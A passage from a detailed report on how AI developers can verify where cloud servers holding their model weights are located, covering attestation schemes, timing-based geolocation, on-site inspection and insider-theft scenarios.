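Rezabek and colleagues also prove mathematically that an attacker who controls the host software can do no better against DCEA than against an ideal TEE that could prove it was in the cloud. The proof, like the table of attacks, assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware.

To measure the delay, they ran each operation 500 times.

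| Operation | Managed service | Bare-metal server |
|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | 0.3 s | 0.55 s |
| Intel TDX quote | 0.05 s | 1.1 s |
| Comparison | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Sum | 0.55 s | 1.85 s |

The comparison figure comes from a similar task, checking a TPM's log against its own registers. Rezabek and colleagues give a total of roughly 0.6 seconds, which fits only the managed service. A bare-metal server can prepare the two quotes at once, which would cut its total to about 1.3 seconds. Even the longer delay hardly matters to a developer that attests a server once before loading hundreds of gigabytes of weights. It would also be short enough for the developer to repeat the check every few minutes and detect a server that had restarted with different software.

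DCEA is still a prototype. Of the five providers that Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google offered everything needed for both versions of DCEA. Microsoft offered Intel TDX on managed virtual machines but not on bare-metal servers. AWS offered it on neither, and the comparison did not cover AWS's Nitro system. DCEA doesn't yet work on AMD's processors because they lack the registers for software that loads after the virtual machine starts.

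The design also requires each virtual TPM to have its own key. If the host software copies a saved virtual machine with the key inside, two machines share one identity, and a developer can't tell which signed a quote. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a public register of keys, similar to Certificate Transparency, where anyone could look for duplicates.

A developer may want to prove to its users that it runs on a reputable cloud without revealing where, but the TPM's certificate can reveal the region and zone. Rezabek and colleagues propose having the confidential virtual machine compare the evidence and send users only a yes or no. They also outline a version based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Users could then confirm that the certificate came from one of several approved providers without learning which. The providers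 would first have to publish the lists this requires, and Rezabek and colleagues expect persuading them to be the main difficulty.

### What each scheme proves

| | Google's host registry | POE | DCEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a successful check proves, if the provider is honest | The host is Google's and in a stated region; the quote comes from a particular rented machine | The server belongs to a named owner | The workload runs on a server with a TPM that the provider certified; on bare metal, the server also started approved host software |
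| Who vouches for the processor | Intel | Intel | Intel |
| Who vouches for the owner | Google, through its registry | The provider or its delegate, by signing the endorsement | The provider, by certifying the TPM |
| Hardware | Google hosts with Intel TDX | Intel processors with SGX or TDX | Intel TDX and a TPM; bare metal also needs Trusted Execution Technology |
| Availability in October 2026 | In use | Draft format and first tools | Prototype on Google Cloud |

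POE and DCEA could work together, with a provider using POE to identify its whole fleet and a customer using DCEA to check the software on a particular host. Google's registry is the only practical choice for a developer that wants to use one of the schemes now.

All of them identify the server's main processor, but a large model's weights are in accelerators most of the time. Because NVIDIA's attestation reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine, the developer would need another way to confirm that an accelerator is attached to the server it has identified.

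### Why the provider can still cheat

An executive at the provider could let an espionage team into the right hall to fit a device to a server's memory. The server would still be in the registry, its endorsement would still be valid and the host would already have started approved software. Every check would succeed, because the server does belong to the provider and is in its data centre. Rezabek and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the provider does not tamper with its hardware.

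The provider also decides which servers to vouch for. An insider who can edit the registry or sign endorsements could add a server in a private laboratory, and the developer's key server would then send that server the decryption key. If the provider owned the laboratory, a POE for the server would be true, because the endorsement claims only ownership. Proof of cloud can therefore expose an outsider who impersonates the provider, but it does not test whether the provider is honest.

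Rezabek and colleagues defend this choice on economic grounds. They treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" that would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain from a physical attack. Flashbots adds that anyone who uses a TEE in the cloud already relies on the operator not to tamper with it. On this view, proof of cloud adds no new assumption. It lets customers check an assumption that was previously unstated and identifies the company they are relying on.

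This is a good defence for the traders Flashbots has in mind, who distrust one another and whoever operates the shared machine, while Google has no obvious stake in their trades. It is weaker for a model developer, because a provider that builds competing models is not a neutral party. A developer that rents directly from Google also already knows who its provider is. It does gain protection against a garage server, including one with a stolen attestation key.

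Naming the provider makes it more accountable only if someone can discover a violation. A signed endorsement would be useful evidence if the server were found outside the provider's data centre. But if someone attaches a device inside the data centre for a night and then removes it, the endorsement remains accurate and gives the developer no reason to investigate.

Someone other than the provider could vouch for the servers. POE allows the signer and the owner to be different organisations. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted certifier could vouch for servers outside the big clouds, using tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors. An inspector who visits a developer's hall could also record each server's identifier and sign the endorsements. The developer could then refuse to send decryption keys to any server she had not endorsed. That would stop an insider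 from adding a laboratory server to the list, but the inspector would have to return, or send someone, whenever the provider replaced a machine.

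## Estimating a server's location from signal delay

With proof of cloud, the developer relies on the provider's signed records of where its servers are. Timing a server's replies gives the developer independent evidence of its location. No signal travels faster than light, so a server that replies quickly must be nearby.

### From a reply time to a distance

The developer needs a landmark, which is a server at a known place that it controls or trusts. The landmark sends a nonce to the machine, the machine signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this takes. The result limits how far away the machine can be:

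distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km through a vacuum in one millisecond. The signal has to reach the server and return, so the server can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. Light is about a third slower in ordinary optical fibre, which reduces the limit to about 100 km.

A strict bound uses the speed of light in a vacuum because the developer doesn't control the route. Suppose the server is 140 km away and the provider connects it by microwave radio, which travels through air at almost that speed. A signal could make the round trip in 0.93 milliseconds. A developer that assumed the signal travelled through fibre would wrongly conclude that the server was within 93 km.

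Subtracting too much processing time causes the same error. If the developer allows 2 milliseconds for the signature and the machine needs only 1, the provider can use the spare millisecond to keep the machine 150 km farther away. The developer should subtract only the shortest time the signature could take, or subtract nothing, which makes the bound looser but keeps it valid. Network congestion can only delay a reply, so the developer should also send many messages and use the fastest reply.

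### An example with three landmarks

Suppose landmark B is 400 km east of landmark A, and landmark C is 300 km north of the point halfway between them. The provider says the server is at that halfway point. After subtracting processing time, the fastest round trips take 2.4 milliseconds from A, 2.6 from B and 3.4 from C. The server must therefore be within 360 km of A, 390 km of B and 510 km of C. The developer draws circles with these radii around the landmarks on a map and compares them with some possible sites.

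| Possible site | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claimed site | 200 km | 200 km | 300 km | Possible |
| 150 km north of it | 250 km | 250 km | 150 km | Possible |
| 250 km south of it | 320 km | 320 km | 550 km | Too far from C |
| 400 km west of it | 200 km | 600 km | 500 km | Too far from B |

The server must be where all three circles overlap. This area is about 350 km wide and more than 500 km long, and covers roughly 140,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Greece. The developer can't tell from the delays whether the server is at the claimed site or the one 150 km north of it.

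A closer landmark would help much more than several distant ones. If a landmark in the same city got a reply in 0.2 milliseconds, the server would have to be within 30 km of it, and the other three circles would not narrow the area further.

### What added delay can and cannot do

A provider can delay a reply to make the server seem farther away, but it can't make the server seem nearer, because the machine would have to sign the nonce before receiving it. If the provider delays every reply to A by one millisecond, the circle around A grows from 360 to 510 km. The server is still inside the circle, but the developer knows its location less precisely.

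This protection applies to a bound, but not to every method of estimating a location. A program can also convert each delay into a likely distance and look for the point that best fits these distances. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes work by Kohls and Diaz that finds this point by gradual optimisation. The estimate is usually much narrower than the overlap of the circles, but a provider can move it by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. A developer that suspects its provider should use the bound to reject a location and treat the estimate as weaker evidence.

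A server can also add delay for an honest reason, to keep its exact location private. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor for AI hardware that could delay its replies until they are only just fast enough to confirm that it is in the expected region. Alternatively, the processor could time messages to a landmark itself, without identifying itself, and then sign a statement that it is somewhere in an allowed area. A provider that keeps its addresses confidential might accept this kind of check, because it reveals no more than the general area.

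### Who answered the message

The developer also has to know which machine replied, because the provider could otherwise put any computer near the landmark and have it answer. The machine therefore signs its reply with a private key that should never leave its hardware. Advanced AI chips already contain unique cryptographic identifiers that allow this, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), and manufacturers could automate the timing check with a firmware update.

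If someone extracts the key, they can copy it to a computer in the claimed city and take the real machine anywhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each GPU by physical characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. The prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. A data centre has tens of thousands of similar chips, so those tests don't show that the method would work there.

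Forwarding messages through a relay near the landmark adds a delay that the check can detect. If the real server is 1,000 km from the relay, the delay is at least 6.7 milliseconds. But a provider could keep a second genuine machine near the landmark and send only the timing messages to it, while the developer's weights run on a server elsewhere. The second machine would pass the check because it also has a valid key and is close enough to answer in time.

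To prevent this relay attack, the developer has to tie the timing check to the machine that receives the weights, for example by requiring the signed reply to include the TEE's temporary public key. This is harder for accelerators because their attestation reports don't identify the virtual machine they serve, so a fast reply from an accelerator in the right city doesn't show that it holds the weights.

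The developer should also choose its landmarks carefully. If the provider runs them, it can falsify the times they report. Even when a landmark reports accurate times, its recorded position may be wrong, in which case the circle has the wrong centre and may exclude the server's true location.

### How accurate the measurements have been

For years, researchers have used signal delay to locate cloud machines. *GeoFINDR* (2025) compares its method with three earlier ones, CBDG, IGOD and VLOC. CBDG and IGOD used landmarks on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers, while VLOC used ordinary websites. GeoFINDR used RIPE Atlas, a network of small measurement devices that volunteers host.

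| Method | Landmarks | Assumed provider | Location error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBDG | PlanetLab | Economically rational | Median 166 km; under 626 km in 90% of cases |
| IGOD | PlanetLab | Economically rational | Average 88.5 km |
| VLOC | Websites | Dishonest | 150 km at best |
| GeoFINDR | RIPE Atlas | Dishonest | Average 22.6 km; 22.1 km at best |

The first two results assume that the provider acts in its economic interest. This presumably means that it might move data to a cheaper country but wouldn't pay to falsify the measurements. The results are therefore of limited use against a provider that wants to steal weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

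GeoFINDR improves on the earlier methods partly by choosing better landmarks. It starts with landmarks near the provider's declared location, selects those whose delays vary with distance similarly to the virtual machine's, and calculates a central point from their positions. Its average error of 22.6 km is small enough to distinguish most cities. But because this is an average, the machine may be farther than that from the calculated point.

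*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the strict bound on a rented cloud GPU, treating the provider's region label as untrusted. It drew a light-speed circle around each landmark and checked whether the GPU could be at its true site or at any of 11 decoy sites around the world. The method accepted the true site and rejected nine of the decoys. A provider could have named either of the other two without contradicting the measurements.

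The same experiment shows why landmarks need checking. Of the 169 measurement probes that responded, one reported a reply in under a millisecond, which was physically impossible from its distant registered location, so that location was probably wrong. The software looked for the position consistent with the largest number of probes and discarded the faulty probe. This works against occasional mistakes, but a provider that controlled most of the probes could make the accurate ones look faulty.

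The software also hashes the host's identity, the test time, the landmarks and their replies into one value, so a developer can detect later changes to the record.

### NVIDIA's location software

Most recent work on locating AI chips aims to stop smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and smugglers sometimes buy them through companies in countries where the sale is legal. In *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the US export-control office had no reliable way to know where chips end up after they are first exported.

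In December 2025, Reuters reported in a story carried by Hong Kong's The Standard that NVIDIA had built and privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country its chips were in. The software would use the chips' confidential-computing features and measure delays to servers that NVIDIA runs. An NVIDIA official said it would be as accurate as other internet-based services. It would be available first on Blackwell chips, which have better security features for attestation than earlier generations.

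In its own announcement that month, NVIDIA described the product as an optional service for monitoring power use, temperature and errors across a fleet of GPUs, and did not mention timing. The operator installs an open-source program that sends measurements to NVIDIA but can't change how the GPUs work. NVIDIA also said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. That claim is compatible with Reuters' account, because software can estimate a location from signal delays without a tracking device in the chip.

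NVIDIA released the service, called Fleet Intelligence, in May 2026. It is free for operators of Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). It uses NVIDIA's remote attestation service to check the integrity of the GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses data from the servers and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be.

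On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that the service, which had been optional, would become mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI processors. By then the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it has not said what happens to a company that refuses to comply.

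### The US Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to legally require location checks on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text is more flexible than the tracking law that news reports often describe. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, for example, says that the bill would require chipmakers to track their processors. But the definition of a "chip security mechanism" quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, includes periodic on-site audits as one option. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to decide which mechanism to require.

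Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects to requiring only periodic audits. She wants them to be random or at very short notice, for the same reason that unannounced visits test a cloud provider better.

The industry and its critics disagree about how practical the timing method is. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster acknowledges that they put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA has not confirmed his account.

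The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, concluded in September 2026 that timing signals were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it harder to argue that such checks are impractical, but it doesn't show how well they resist cheating.

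According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders approved attaching the bill to the annual defence act with few changes in early December 2026. Congress still had to pass the defence act, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

### What a developer can reuse

A smuggler has physical possession of the chips and wants to deceive the people checking them. A developer that suspects its provider faces the same problem as those checkers, so it can reuse the main parts of an anti-smuggling system: landmarks the provider doesn't control, keys inside the chips and repeated checks. NVIDIA would be a useful operator of such landmarks because it is neither the provider nor the developer.

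But NVIDIA designed Fleet Intelligence for the company that operates the GPUs, and when a developer rents from a cloud company, that company is the provider. The developer would need a contract that entitles it to the location results, preferably sent by NVIDIA so that the provider can't edit them. It would also need another method for locating any weights on AI chips that Google or Amazon designed.

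The Chip Security Act would help even less directly. Its location requirement covers chips exported to a foreign country or moved within one, so it wouldn't apply to an NVIDIA accelerator that stays in a data centre in Virginia. Chipmakers would report suspected smuggling to the US government, not to developers whose models run on the chips.

The two problems also differ greatly in geographic scale. Officials want to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (IAPS, 2024), which much of the later work cites, uses Japan and China as its case study. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the idea to Apple's Find My, which is misleading if readers expect to locate a chip as precisely as a lost phone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the timing method "relatively low precision".

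A developer has checked a hall's door log and wants to know whether a server is in that hall. The table shows how much each extra distance adds to a signal's round-trip time at the speed of light.

| Places to tell apart | Distance between them | Added round-trip time |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 1,000 km | 6.7 milliseconds |
| Cities | 100 km | 0.67 milliseconds |
| Buildings on a campus | 500 m | 3.3 microseconds |
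| Cages in a hall | 15 m | 100 nanoseconds |
| Neighbouring racks | 60 cm | 4 nanoseconds |

GeoFINDR's average error of 22.6 km corresponds to about 150 microseconds, or 45 times the difference between the two buildings. Routers can delay an internet message by more than that. A distant landmark could help reveal that someone had moved a server to another country, but not that they had moved it across the street. In northern Virginia, where many data centres are close together, the developer couldn't use it to determine which company's building the server was in.

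### A timing device inside the cage

The developer can locate servers much more precisely by moving the landmark into the cage. It would install a small, tamper-resistant device with its own signing key and connect it directly to each server. A timing error of 100 nanoseconds then means an error of about 15 metres in distance at the speed of light. If someone moved a server to a hall 200 metres away and ran a cable back, the reply would take at least 1.3 microseconds, which the device would easily detect.

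Electronics can measure 100 nanoseconds fairly easily, and a single device needs no second clock. The server's response time is a bigger problem. When Rezabek and colleagues tested DCEA, a TPM on a bare-metal server took about 0.55 seconds to sign a quote. If that time varied by a thousandth, the distance estimate would be uncertain by more than 80 km.

The server therefore has to answer quickly and sign afterwards, a method called distance bounding. A secure component in the server first picks 128 secret random bits and sends their hash to the timing device. The device then sends its own random bits one at a time, and the component immediately returns each bit unchanged if the corresponding secret bit is 0, or flipped if it is 1. After 128 rounds, the component reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange.

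To reply in time, a distant server would have to send each answer before the question arrived, so it would have only a 50% chance of being right each time. A helper near the device would face the same odds, because it wouldn't know the secret bits. Neither could realistically guess all 128 answers. But someone who had extracted the server's signing key could run the whole exchange on another machine in the cage, so the key still needs physical protection.

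Installing such a system would take a lot of work from both companies. Each server needs a circuit that responds within a few nanoseconds, with almost no variation. If this circuit is on a separate card, the exchange locates only the card, and an insider could take the server and leave the card in the cage. The circuit should therefore be part of the processor or accelerator, which requires the chip manufacturer's help. The connection also has to avoid ordinary network switches, because their delays vary too much.

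The provider would have to allow another company's equipment into its data centre, power it and let somebody inspect it. The provider could reasonably worry that the device might spy on other customers or interfere with the servers. Connecting the device only through a single cable that carries nothing but the timing exchange would reduce this risk, and the provider could examine the design before installation.

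The timing device also has to stay in place, because an insider could move it to a private laboratory together with the servers without changing the distances between them. The developer could have an inspector bolt the device to the building, record its position and make sure a camera covers it. A motion sensor could erase the device's key if someone moved it. Measurements from outside landmarks could show that the device was still in the right region, but not that it was in the right building.

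Quantum physics might eventually make location checks harder to cheat. Help Net Security's *Quantum position verification could lock remote hackers out, NIST shows* (2026) describes an experiment in which NIST physicists placed two verifying stations 195 metres apart in a research building. One station sent a device between them one photon from an entangled pair, in which measuring one photon reveals a property of the other. Both stations also sent random numbers that determined how the device measured its photon. Accomplices elsewhere who tried to copy the photon would disturb it, and the stations would detect that the two photons' measurements were no longer correlated.

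Each check took two to four minutes and used at least 30 million rounds, according to UA.News' *Фізики у США вперше продемонстрували квантову перевірку місцезнаходження*, citing Live Science. Nearly all of the 335 checks succeeded. They confirmed location to within an area about 4.5 times smaller than a comparable non-quantum method could guarantee. The experiment was secure against attackers with little or no quantum equipment.

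This method doesn't require a secret key in the device, so stealing one wouldn't help. However, it confirms only the location of the photon-measuring equipment. A data centre would still have to tie that equipment to a particular server. Scott Glancy, one of the NIST physicists, expects practical use to be more than a decade away.

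## Combining the evidence in one data centre

A developer might have a signed attestation from a server, video of a sealed rack and a log of everyone who entered the hall. All of these could be genuine while the weights are in another room, because none of them shows that the processor that signed the attestation is in the rack on the video. To use the records together, the developer has to tie a key inside a particular processor to a particular place in the building, and keep checking that the processor is still there.

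### Binding a server to its rack

An inspector can establish this link when the provider installs the servers. She could work for the developer or an independent firm, but not for the provider. For each server, she would:

1. Open the case and compare the parts with the manufacturer's record.
2. Close and seal the case, mount it in the rack, and write down its serial number, its position, the seal number and which cameras cover it.
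3. Unplug every network cable, connect her own computer directly and send a nonce. The server replies with an attestation that contains its processor's identifier.
4. Record the identifiers of the accelerators in the same case.
5. Sign the list and send it to the developer's key server, which then releases decryption keys only to machines on the list.

She has to unplug the network cables because the case might contain only a relay that forwards each question to a machine elsewhere. Pulling out the power cord wouldn't expose this, because the answers would stop whether the case held the real machine or only a relay. Without network cables, a relay can't get an answer unless it contains a radio, which she could look for while the case is open.

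To compare the parts, the inspector needs a reliable record of what should be there. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has fields for the server model, processor, GPUs and firmware, with evidence from the manufacturer or the company that assembled the system. NIST has published a guide to checking that a computer's components and firmware are genuine and that nobody has unexpectedly altered them. This check matters because attackers can tamper with servers, cables, cooling or power systems before installation, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns, and an inspector who misses a hidden device will seal it inside the case.

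Recording the accelerators lets the key server reject a report that an attacker substitutes from any other accelerator, even a genuine one. The attacker could still move a recorded accelerator to another server, but he would have to open a sealed case to do it.

The inspector then makes unannounced visits and repeats the direct test on a random sample of servers each time. If an insider has replaced one of 400 servers and she tests 20 per visit, she has a 5% chance of finding the replacement on each visit and about a 46% chance over 12 visits, provided it stays in place. If someone attaches a device and removes it between visits, she can find at most a damaged seal.

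Attestation assumes that nobody has attached a device to the processor's memory. After an inspected installation, the seals and cameras help test that assumption. The developer can use the list of identifiers to tell which cases and camera views matter.

### Apple's hardware inspection

Apple already inspects hardware in a similar way for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Apple designed the service to protect users' data, including from its own staff, and the threat model includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access to a server.

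According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company inventories each server's parts during manufacturing and takes high-resolution images of them. It then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources while an outside observer watches. Apple then issues a certificate for keys held in that server's security hardware. A user's device won't send data to a server without a valid certificate.

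Apple (2026) describes an audit of this process from May 2025 to April 2026. Each server must pass five checks, and people from three separate teams must take part before Apple issues certificates. The signing keys stay offline, and the process includes a check that nobody has used them outside the sessions for issuing certificates. The auditor concluded that the controls were effective.

However, the audit excluded physical security at Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, which run some of the buildings Apple uses. Apple reviews these companies' own audit reports once a year. It expects them to withdraw access within 24 hours of deactivating someone's record, review who has access every quarter, and keep footage of the entrances to server areas for 90 days. Apple therefore has detailed evidence about its servers, but in these buildings it relies on ordinary audits for evidence of who could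 reach the servers. As Apple describes it, the certificate covers a server, not the rack or building that contains it.

Private Cloud Compute also limits the damage from a compromised server by preventing anyone from directing a chosen user's requests to it. The attacker can read only the small portion of requests that happen to arrive there. This protects model weights much less well, because every server or group of servers running the same model holds a copy of the weights, and any copy is enough for an attacker.

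In 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which makes it a closer match for a developer that rents servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in use. For components that could expose user data if compromised, software attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone should not be enough to impersonate one of these servers. Apple also controls which software its devices trust.

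The announcement doesn't mention Apple inspectors or cameras in Google's data halls, and Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a preview that summer. Google also has less reason to steal these weights than most rivals would have, because it helped Apple build the models with technology from Gemini.

### Aarne's and MIRI's proposals

Aarne, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes extending evidence of this kind to the whole data centre by connecting attestation to the cameras and access controls. Processors, GPUs and network chips can already attest separately. A developer could use the combined evidence to show a regulator that it currently meets security requirements, or to deploy a model abroad more securely. Aarne expects commercial benefits to encourage companies to build such systems, but governments could mandate them only once the standards he calls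 for exist.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, has published a more detailed design. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how rival states such as the United States and China could check what each other's data centres are computing. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in it.

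Cankaya would put a network tap on every link out of a group of servers, which could be as small as a few hundred accelerators. An optical splitter copies the signal, the tap hashes the traffic, and the inspecting side receives only the hashes. The owner keeps the traffic or a way to reproduce it. Later, the inspecting side picks some hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching traffic to isolated computers inside the data centre, which rerun the computation and compare the results. An owner that can't produce the traffic fails the check.

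The design also depends on physical security. Cankaya proposes continuously monitoring the perimeter and the taps' cables, as well as who enters and which devices they touch. Sensors would check for suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would examine samples of the seals, sensors and other equipment from time to time. He doesn't expect tamper-evident hardware to make this monitoring unnecessary in the foreseeable future.

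Cankaya is optimistic mainly because the cheater wants to stay hidden. An attacker who needs secrecy has to avoid every check every time, whereas one who doesn't mind exposure can keep trying. This helps a developer too, since an executive who steals weights would want to keep it secret. But to expose a theft, the developer has to be able to tell it from a broken sensor, and Cankaya acknowledges that both sides need a procedure for this in advance. A contract could avoid some disputes by requiring the provider to replace any server with an unexplained gap in its records, whether or not the developer can prove malice.

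A developer could use a simpler version of the MIRI design. Cankaya's design has to hide the traffic from the inspecting side, but most traffic from a developer's own servers is the developer's data, so the developer could keep the full record. The provider would mainly need to know that the tap was not collecting anything about other customers. A splitter on the tap's output would let the provider see everything the tap sends.

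Cankaya also describes a timed test of whether a machine holds particular data. Reading from a server's own memory takes roughly 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, and fetching the data from another server adds another 1 or 2 microseconds. A developer might confirm that the server in the rack holds its weights by requesting random pieces of them and timing the replies. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a test over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's, and the test couldn't rule out a second copy elsewhere.

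He leaves secure installation of the taps out of scope and lists it as an open question. The MIRI design therefore still needs something like the inspector's visit.

### A manager arranges an unrecorded hour

In both examples below, a developer rents a locked hall with 400 servers. An inspector has installed the servers as described above, the cameras send signed hashes to the developer, and the developer runs its own key server.

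A senior manager at the provider wants to give two people an hour with one server. He has the badge administrator switch off the door reader at 02:00 on the pretext of maintenance, and tells the guard to expect two contractors. The two people break the seal, shut the server down and fit a device beside its memory. At 02:14, the developer's monitoring shows that the server has stopped responding, and the manager can't hide the outage.

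When the server restarts, it loses the weights from memory and has to request the decryption key again. If the developer withholds the key after any restart it didn't approve, the device has no weights to read. The visitors might still steal the server's attestation key and use it from another building. The developer should therefore remove that server's identity from the list until the provider has replaced the processor, even if the seal looks intact.

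The manager can probably direct the badge administrator, the guard, the technician and the host software administrator. The key server would still stop this theft, and he can't give orders to the people who run it. He would also need to recruit either the inspector who approves the server's return or an employee of the developer who can override the rule.

He could avoid this by reporting a faulty memory module and asking the developer to approve a repair. The restart would then be expected, so someone from the developer's side would have to watch the technician open the case. He could also cut the power to the whole hall. Withholding keys from all 400 servers would shut down the service, so the developer would be under pressure to release the keys quickly. The developer could first restore the servers whose racks nobody approached on the video, if the cameras had backup power.

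A visitor who doesn't shut down a server is harder to detect. IAPS considers today's AI hardware poorly defended against attacks that measure electromagnetic or power emissions to infer secrets such as encryption keys. Someone might leave a receiver near a rack without breaking a seal or causing an outage. The cameras could show this, but a well-prepared insider might make the footage misleading. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture* describes servers that treat circuit boards, connectors and cables as untrusted, partly because of "rogue hardware operations". This reduces what a visitor can read from a cable, but the chips may still give off useful signals.

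If the door log, the work tickets and the cameras each missed one intrusion in five and failed independently, all three would miss the same intrusion only once in 125 intrusions. But a manager who controls the staff responsible for all three can make them fail together, so the developer gains more from adding one record outside the manager's control than from adding several within it.

### A new instance starts outside the hall

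Demand rises one evening, and the developer's software requests another machine. An insider changes the provider's scheduling system so that the request goes to a server in a different room, where an accomplice has attached a device to the memory. Nobody enters the monitored hall, so the door log and cameras there record nothing unusual.

The machine belongs to the provider, so it can pass a check against a host registry. It is also close enough to pass location checks that use landmarks elsewhere in the region, and its attestation is genuine. But the inspector never recorded its processor, so the developer's key server does not send it the decryption key.

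The insider needs someone who can add a server to the list. The easiest target may be an honest employee. If the service is slowing down and the provider offers a spare machine that hasn't been inspected yet, the person on call may approve an exception. Keeping a few inspected servers idle would cost money but make such exceptions less tempting.

The insider could instead use an attestation key from a listed server, but he would first have to steal it. If the developer required a timing check before each release, a timing device in the hall would then show that the server using the key was farther away. He could also carry a listed server out of the hall, but its removal should appear on video and in the outage records.

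| Check | Unrecorded hour | Instance outside the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Door log | May show a gap when the reader stops | Shows nothing unusual |
| Signed video | Shows the visitors unless someone misleads the cameras | Shows nothing unusual |
| Seals | May show damage | Intact |
| Developer's outage record | Shows the server going offline | Shows nothing unusual |
| Ordinary attestation | Can pass after the restart | Can pass |
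| Host registry | Passes | Passes |
| Distant timing landmarks | Pass | Pass if the machine is nearby |
| Timing device in the hall | Passes after the restart | Fails |
| Inspected list on the key server | Stops the release if the developer suspends restarted servers | Stops the release |
| Network tap around the hall | Shows a large transfer, but not a drive that someone carries out | Shows nothing unless data leaves the hall |
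| Annual audit | Unlikely to sample this visit | Unlikely to examine this request |

The list can't stop someone from running a copy of the weights without contacting the developer's key server. An insider might have taken that copy from a training cluster, a backup or another cloud. The list also helps little when the provider runs the inference service itself and controls the keys.

A network tap could help reveal a copy of the model's weights being sent out of the hall. Sending one terabyte of weights at 100 gigabits per second would take 80 seconds and be hard to miss. At one megabyte per second, it would take about 11.6 days and might blend in with ordinary answers to users. To detect the slower transfer, the developer would need to know fairly precisely how much traffic those answers should produce.

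### Who should hold the evidence

| Holder | What this makes easier | Who could falsify or misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Protecting other customers and repairing faults quickly | The provider's managers |
| Developer | Detecting changes the provider makes afterwards | The developer's staff, who could also misuse footage |
| Third party | Resolving a dispute between the companies | An inspector who takes a bribe or depends on one side for work |
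| Several jointly | Exposing a change by any one of them | A group large enough to approve a false record |

Cankaya prefers joint control, with both sides receiving identical hashes. His isolated computers would come from at least three sources, including one trusted by the owner, one by the inspecting side and one by a third party. The computers would release a result only if their outputs matched. Apple also requires several teams to approve its certificates, but all of them report to Apple, so its approval process has the same weakness as Google's two-person rule.

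A developer might give the provider, the inspector and itself one signature each for approving additions to the server list. If any two signatures were enough, the provider and a bribed inspector could add a server without the developer's approval. The developer's signature should therefore always be required, although this also lets a careless or dishonest employee of the developer delay urgent work.

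When a theft involves several people, they are another source of evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) discusses interviews and whistleblower programmes as ways to check compliance with international AI agreements. In the example of the unrecorded hour, a guard or technician could report the visit if the developer gave the provider's staff a confidential way to do so. But this depends on their loyalty and how much they know, and the manager may have told each of them only a harmless part of what was happening.

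### A guarded cage or a separate building

A developer could post its own guards at the cage instead of relying only on records. The manager could no longer let someone in by instructing the provider's guard, so he would have to deceive or recruit one of the developer's guards. The provider would still control the building, the power and the cables outside the cage, and it would need access to the cage in case of fire.

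Some providers already separate customers' equipment in this way. Lambda, for example, sells a private cloud with servers and network equipment dedicated to one customer. But Lambda continues to provide operational support, so a customer with exclusive use of a server may not have exclusive control over who can touch it.

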